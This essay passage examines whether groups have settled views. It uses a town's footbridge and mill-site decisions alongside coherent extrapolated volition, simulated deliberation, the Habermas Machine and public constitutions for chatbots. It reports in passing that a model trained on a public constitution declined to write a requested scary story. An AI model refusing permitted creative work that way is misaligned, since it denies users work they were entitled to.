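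Suppose the residents would have supported the sale if the bridge engineer had spoken first and opposed it if a local historian had, and nothing about the town makes one order more natural than the other. The sentence "They would have supported it" is then false on Lewis's view and neither true nor false on Stalnaker's. Their dispute matters less here because, on either view, a system that reports support has not found a truth. An epistemicist could still insist that there is a hidden fact, but the system would not have found it by examining evidence about the town.

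Making the if-clause more exact helps, because there may well be a fact about what residents would have answered if the clerk had posted them a particular question last Monday. But the town could ask many such questions, and the result may depend on whether the question mentions repairs, so somebody has to decide which imagined survey represents the town.

A prediction can also be a probability. If 70 out of 100 well-run discussions would end in support for the sale and 30 in opposition, a researcher can discover that split. A researcher who reports only that "the town would support the sale" leaves out the 30 that would end in opposition.

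Yudkowsky recognizes that even one person could reach different conclusions through different deliberations. He imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks how Fred would want someone to program a safe AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible versions of him would probably write different programs. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's present and extrapolated wishes *distance*. It is short if the person would readily agree after an explanation, as Fred would about the diamond, and long if the person would find the result incomprehensible. When the distance is short, the way a person deliberates usually has little effect on the conclusion. Telling residents what a new handrail costs is a short extrapolation, whereas their views could much more easily go either way over three days of witnesses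 and argument.

### Reports that make themselves true

A report of a group's view can also change the group. Suppose the mayor announces that "this is a town that doesn't sell its landmarks". Nobody had thought about the footbridge before, but residents like the claim and repeat it, and by summer most of them oppose the sale. The mayor's claim is now true. Groups often acquire views this way, and it need not involve deceit.

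In *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, the philosopher Maura Tumulty (2014) describes the same effect in individuals. Her example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that intelligence does not differ by race. Yet a sophisticated question surprises Juliet more when it comes from a student of colour, and she works harder to find the good idea in a white student's bad prose. Tumulty argues that "Juliet believes the races are intellectually equal" may be neither true nor false, because Juliet only partly thinks and acts as someone with that belief would. Saying that she believes it can still be appropriate, because it holds her to a standard she already accepts, and the statement may become true as she tries to live up to that standard.

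In the town's case, this shows that a report can be useful before it is true. It doesn't show that the mayor discovered anything, since a view that exists by the summer need not have existed in the spring. Perhaps a different announcement, that "this is a practical town that lets business pay for its handrails", would have caught on just as easily. If so, the mayor chose which view the town would come to hold. By changing the residents, he would have had more influence than the clerk, who only described them with her counting rule.

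The mayor contributes less if the group was already heading towards the view. Tumulty borrows an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A badly prepared student reads out that a car's spark is produced in the carburettor. The teacher asks the class what he means, and a classmate replies, "He means the cylinder, sir." The student may never have had that thought, but he was trying to describe an engine, so the classmate only had to know where the spark occurs. The mayor would be like the classmate if the town had already resolved to keep advertising off its historic structures, but without any such aim he has nothing to complete.

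Tumulty also warns against assuming that someone who lacks one attitude must hold another. A person who can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two" isn't necessarily singing a different song. Similarly, a town that doesn't favour the sale doesn't necessarily oppose it, but a system that allows only "for" and "against" will report that it does.

### Making up one's own mind

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks what a person should do when the right decision depends on a question that no fact settles. His example is deliberately strange. Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, which will alter him so much that it will be indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is still Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that costs him about $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about himself. Williams gives the outcomes these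 values:

| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha simply had a 50 percent chance of surviving, he could average each row. Investing would be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. When Alpha's survival is indeterminate, Williams's model treats each column as one acceptable way of settling the question, instead of averaging across them. Investing is best in one column and refusing in the other, so Alpha may do either, and Williams suggests he pick at random.

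Once Alpha has picked, he has to stick to his choice. Suppose he invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. If Alpha is not Omega, he should accept. But investing and then cancelling would leave him with 5 in the first column and −95 in the second, both worse than the 10 or −90 he would have had by refusing at the start. On the interpretation that attracts Williams most, Alpha avoids this by making up his mind about whether he is Omega. He forms this new belief knowing that he has no grounds for it.

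Williams's model therefore supports the step from indeterminacy to choice, because when the facts don't settle the answer, the person who has to act chooses it. But Alpha is deciding about his own survival, whereas a system that infers the town's view is making up other people's minds for them. In the model, it even matters whether Alpha makes the choice himself. If he flips a coin to decide, and gets an extra point for doing so, the result is worth 56 in the first column and −94 in the second. That is worse than investing in the first column and worse than refusing in the second, so he may not use the coin, even though picking at random himself would give him the same chances.

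The consistency requirement is useful for groups too. An official who says in May that the town prefers the park because it has the most first-place votes should not switch to the Borda count in June to justify a different project. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory and defends the view that no basic rule of rationality ties together what a person does at different times. If she is right, the official who switches may not be irrational. Residents could still complain that being free to switch lets the official get whatever answer she wants each time.

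Williams's rejection of compromise is harder to apply to groups. In his example, a patient is on the borderline between life and death. An excellent, expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and giving no treatment is best if the patient is dead. A cheap, mediocre treatment is not best in either case, so it is ruled out under his model. But a plan to put a small park beside a small market hall might be many residents' real second choice. The clerk could add that plan to the list and ask people to rank it, and there is no equivalent step in the patient's case.

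### Coherent extrapolated volition

In a 2004 essay for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should begin by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

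Yudkowsky distinguishes *spread*, where a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable, from *muddle*, where it is contradictory, as when a man would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. The AI he proposes would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and have little spread or muddle. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, it would leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, because it "does not guess". His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, again limits the AI to what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common.

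To that extent, the proposal escapes the argument, because the AI would not report a single answer where there isn't one. Part of its work would be ordinary discovery. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 percent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on something. Once we define a perfect extrapolation, that percentage is unknown, and the AI is estimating it.

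Inferring a view involves choice when someone decides what counts as an extrapolation and how to combine the results. In Yudkowsky's account, a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. Studying humanity more closely will not show how many weak wishes balance a strong one. Yudkowsky had doubts about building this rule into the AI's starting design. He hoped instead that an adequate first version would work out how people would want to be extrapolated, and then rewrite itself. But he accepts that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, and that different starting points might lead to different final versions, each of them best by its own standard.

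He puts a number on the programmers' influence. If the first version turned out badly, he would let them try about three versions in all, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since log₂ 3 is about 1.6. This measure is helpful for thinking about the temptation to keep trying until one likes the result, but it leaves out the programmers' larger choice of those three versions from all the ones they could have written.

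Yudkowsky's idea of spread also mixes the unknown with the indeterminate. Someone may have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because of quantum randomness, because of unknown facts, or because the calculation is too hard. More evidence or computing power could reduce the spread in the last two cases. An AI can treat all three alike when deciding whether to hold back, but it has to distinguish the first from the other two when deciding whether to investigate further.

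### Simulated deliberation

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, described a more practical scheme as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike 2023) starts from questions that AI systems already face, such as whether to refuse a request for a racist joke or what to say about abortion. Leike expects them to face harder ones, such as which scientific research to pursue. Under his proposal, groups of ordinary people would deliberate about questions of value, and a language model would learn from the records of their discussions. The model could then simulate similar discussions of new questions, far faster than real people could hold them.

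A simulation can be right or wrong about what a real panel would conclude. A developer can check this by keeping some panels' discussions out of the training data and comparing those panels' conclusions with the simulated ones. But the developer also has to choose who sits on the simulated panels, what they read beforehand, and how to combine their final opinions into one answer.

Simulation makes it much easier to vary the method. Each of the Greater Manchester juries took three days, whereas a developer could simulate 1,000 panels with different witnesses and different orders of speaking. If 950 approved a policy, that would be some evidence that the public is disposed to approve it. If 550 did, a developer who reported only that "the public would approve" would be hiding the 450 panels that did not. But synthetic respondents tend to understate how much people disagree, so 950 approvals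 might only reflect a model that makes people too alike. The developer would need to run several real panels on the same question to find out how much real verdicts vary.

*Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis*, an experiment on an online forum, illustrates a cruder problem. Language models debated as representatives of political groups, using prompts that described what each group stood for. The prompt for environmentalists, for example, told the model to emphasize stewardship and climate action. Such a debate can show how those descriptions interact, but the views in it come from whoever wrote the prompts. Training on records of real discussions, as Leike proposes, should reduce this problem but would not remove it on subjects the real panels never discussed.

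### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, keeps real people in the process. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts many group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise majorities, and shows the group the winning draft. Members then write criticisms, and the system produces a revised statement for them to judge. In the researchers' experiments, participants tended to prefer these statements to ones written by human mediators, and their opinions often moved closer together.

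Predicting the rankings is clearly discovery, because members can read the drafts and say whether the system ranked them correctly, but combining the rankings is a choice. For an earlier system from the same company, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues compared several ways of scoring a statement's appeal to the whole group (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*). Suppose five people rate one statement 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, and another 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The first has the higher average, 3.8 against 3.6, and wins a pairwise vote by three to two. The second is better if the aim is to satisfy the least happy member, and the members' ratings don't settle which aim is right.

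The members' approval gives the system a better claim to speak for the group than a simulation has. If all five accept the final statement, they now share a position, whatever they thought beforehand. But people may accept a statement because it leaves out what divides them. Both sides of the footbridge debate could endorse "Any agreement should respect the bridge's character and pay for its upkeep." A council that took this as support for the sale would be making its own choice. The members also communicate only through the machine, so they can't ask one another what they meant by accepting the statement.

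A group might also have accepted several different statements. The researchers could test this by showing similar groups, or the same group on different days, finalist statements that point in different directions. If a group would approve a statement that leans towards selling the name as readily as one that leans against it, the system chose the group's position by choosing which statement to show.

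## What can be done when a decision is due and the group has no view?

The sponsor wants an answer about the footbridge's name by Friday, and a grant for clearing the mill site expires at the end of the month. The council knows that residents have no settled view on either question, but it will affect the outcome even if it lets both deadlines pass. A chatbot is in a similar position whenever someone asks it a question, because refusing to answer is also a response.

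### Asking the group or reporting a range

The council could put the questions to the residents. A vote on the footbridge would give people a reason to think about it, and if the council has promised to follow the result, the town will have a position whatever people thought beforehand. A vote would take time and money, though, and the sponsor may not wait.

In the case of the mill, collecting the same rankings again would be pointless. The clerk could instead ask a new question, such as which of two projects residents would choose in a runoff. But whoever picks the two has as much power as a chair who sets the order of votes. If an official offers Mackie's 100 voters only A and C, C wins and the voters have no chance to choose B. The choice of subjects matters too. A council that consults residents about the footbridge but not about its plan to cut bus services gives them a say only in the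 footbridge.

The clerk could instead report that the park and the market hall each win under some reasonable rule. This is accurate and takes little work, but it leaves the decision open. Councillors can pick the project they already liked and cite the rule that supports it.

### Acting only on agreement

A more cautious council would act only where every admissible rule gives the same result. If every rule ranks housing last, the council can drop housing, and nobody can complain that it chose a convenient way of counting. But the rules may give the same result too rarely for the council to act. For every pair of Mackie's candidates, at least two of the four familiar rules give different rankings, so an official who waited for all four to match would do nothing.

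Doing nothing has advantages, because people have made plans around the existing arrangement and the council can usually change it later. But it favours whoever gains from that arrangement, such as a haulage firm that parks its lorries on the derelict mill site for free.

Keeping the existing arrangement can also be the one outcome that residents clearly reject. They might all prefer any of the three projects to a derelict site, while different voting rules produce different winners among the three. A council that leaves the site alone because "the town can't decide" then gives every resident their last choice. The clerk can find this out only if "leave it as it is" is among the options that people rank. With a new kind of AI system, there may be no existing arrangement to keep until the developer's first release creates one.

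### Drawing lots

A lottery prevents the official from picking the winner. One version draws a ballot at random and chooses that voter's favourite. Each candidate's chance of winning equals the share of voters who favour that candidate, so with Mackie's voters A has a 40 percent chance, B 25 percent and C 35 percent. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite, because a ballot matters only if the official draws it, and then its first choice wins.

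However, this lottery gives the lowest chance to B, who beats both rivals head-to-head, and the highest to A, whom 60 voters rank last. Three times out of four it picks a candidate whom at least 60 of the 100 voters would happily exchange for B. Other lotteries treat B better:

| What the official draws | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voter, whose favourite wins | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| One of the three candidates | 33% | 33% | 33% |
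| One of four rules (plurality, instant runoff, pairwise majority, Borda) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A candidate, by the maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |

So the official still has a choice to make, and it can change B's chances from one in four to a certainty.

Drawing lots works better for small, recurring decisions. A film club that draws a member's favourite every week will give each faction its turn over a year, but the town will build on the mill site only once. A chatbot that drew lots for each user would give people different answers to the same question. That hardly matters for a wedding poem, but it matters a lot if the draw decides whether the chatbot reports a user to the police.

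### Letting someone decide, and keeping it reversible

The council could make the decision itself. Its members can consider things the rankings leave out, such as the cost of drainage, and residents know whom to question and vote out. The drawback is that the councillors' own preferences may determine the choice. The council should announce the choice as its own, not the residents'.

Whoever decides can make mistakes less harmful by preferring steps the town can undo. The sponsor could have a removable sign for a year, and traders could use part of the mill site for a summer. Residents would then have some experience to base a view on.

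A trial favours the market hall, though. By September the traders will have customers and a reason to campaign for it. Nobody can build a block of flats for just one summer, so a preference for reversible steps counts against housing before anyone has considered its merits.

OpenAI gives its models similar advice. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's document on how its models should behave. A model carrying out a task with incomplete instructions should try to minimise irreversible actions, but weigh this against finishing the job quickly and well. Where a user or developer has stated no preference, the model follows a default that they can override, which OpenAI calls its "best guess". Like steering, such defaults suit tone or length better than rules that have to be the same for everybody.

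### Anthropic's public constitution

Developers have already had to decide what to do when public input left some questions open. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. The two organisations used a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible replies against a written list of principles, or constitution. One principle might be "Choose the response that is most respectful."

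Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 American adults used a version of Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on one another's statements. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants contributed 1,127. Moderation removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that a constitution couldn't meet, which left 275. Participants cast 38,252 votes.

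Polis then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting records. For each statement, Huang and colleagues estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two figures to get a score:

score = *P*(agree in group 1) × *P*(agree in group 2).

They added statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. This put the cutoff score at 0.723. After merging similar statements, they had a public constitution of 75 principles.

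A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.723. With 80 percent support in each, it would score 0.64, the average for all the statements, and miss the cutoff. Huang and colleagues acknowledge there was no "true" reference point for the cutoff. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, which is a sensible reason in an experiment, but it means the length of the company's document helped determine how much of the public's input counted.

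*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That is only partly fair. The score was meant to protect minorities, and a statement could not pass if one group firmly rejected it, however large the other group was. But a minority spread evenly across both groups had no such protection.

Some statements, including one that AI should be an ordained minister, failed because few people liked them. Others divided the groups, including two of the researchers' own 21 statements. One would have put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The researchers found no consensus on this basic political conflict, so they left both statements out.

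This was a reasonable way to avoid taking sides in the constitution, but the model still has to respond when a user raises the subject. It also has to choose between principles that people approved, because Huang and colleagues did not ask participants how to trade one off against another. Under the public constitution, the model should be as helpful as possible and also choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story.

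The score also doesn't distinguish opposition from having no view. If 60 percent of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.36, whether the other 40 percent disagree or are unsure. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people tended to pass on, but they published the votes, so other researchers could. That analysis would be useful because more discussion might help people who were unsure, whereas people who firmly disagree may need a compromise.

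### OpenAI's survey and its successor

OpenAI started from an existing document, its Model Spec, instead of asking people to write one. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their rankings. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret the Model Spec differently.

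Researchers and language models turned these gaps into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided what to do with them after an internal review. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the work, OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, as long as it isn't manipulative. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI postponed that change to do more work on safeguards first.

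In those two cases OpenAI gave reasons for not acting on what participants had said, rather than claiming that the public had no view. The reasons have some merit, because people who judge one reply at a time have little cause to think about mass persuasion. But OpenAI judged those reasons itself, and it didn't take the final proposals back to the participants. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research.

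In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues followed up with *CoVal*, which released a dataset from the same survey covering 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for a good reply. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives".

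One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion requires the model to keep to economics and add no religious commentary unless the user asks, while another requires it to explain the Islamic context. Both have positive average ratings. The core version contains neither, but it requires the model to mention gender equality, which people who wanted only the economics might not welcome. Making the list consistent therefore meant deciding, at least in part, whose criteria to keep.

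Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria with 982 people, who ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 percent of the time. The researchers then combined the rankings by averaging each reply's position, which is the Borda count again. The full version put 75 percent of pairs in the same order as this combined ranking, and the core version 76 percent. The four core criteria can therefore predict such a ranking about as well as the whole list, but the result can't show whether another voting rule would have produced a different ranking.

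OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. This process lets the public hold the company responsible, but it doesn't identify the people who decided.

### Calling a clear view unsettled

Officials and companies may be tempted to ignore a group's view by claiming that the group has none. If residents favor opening the library on Sundays by 5,200 to 3,800, but the council would rather not pay the staff, it could announce that opinion is divided and that the town needs another consultation. A company could likewise say that the public has no coherent view of a profitable feature that most people dislike.

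The council could make a clear view look unsettled by asking a vaguer question, treating everyone who didn't reply as undecided, or demanding 85 percent support for Sunday opening. That last demand is easy to expose by asking whether 85 percent want the library closed on Sundays. If they don't, closing fails the same test, and the council is relying on the existing hours staying in place by default.

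This would be harder if anyone who said that a group has no view had to publish their evidence. The clerk could do that for the mill and the footbridge, but the council would have no evidence to publish about the library.

The council may still have a good reason to keep the library closed on Sundays. If the reason is money, the council can say so and publish the cost of opening, and residents can argue about whether it is worth paying.
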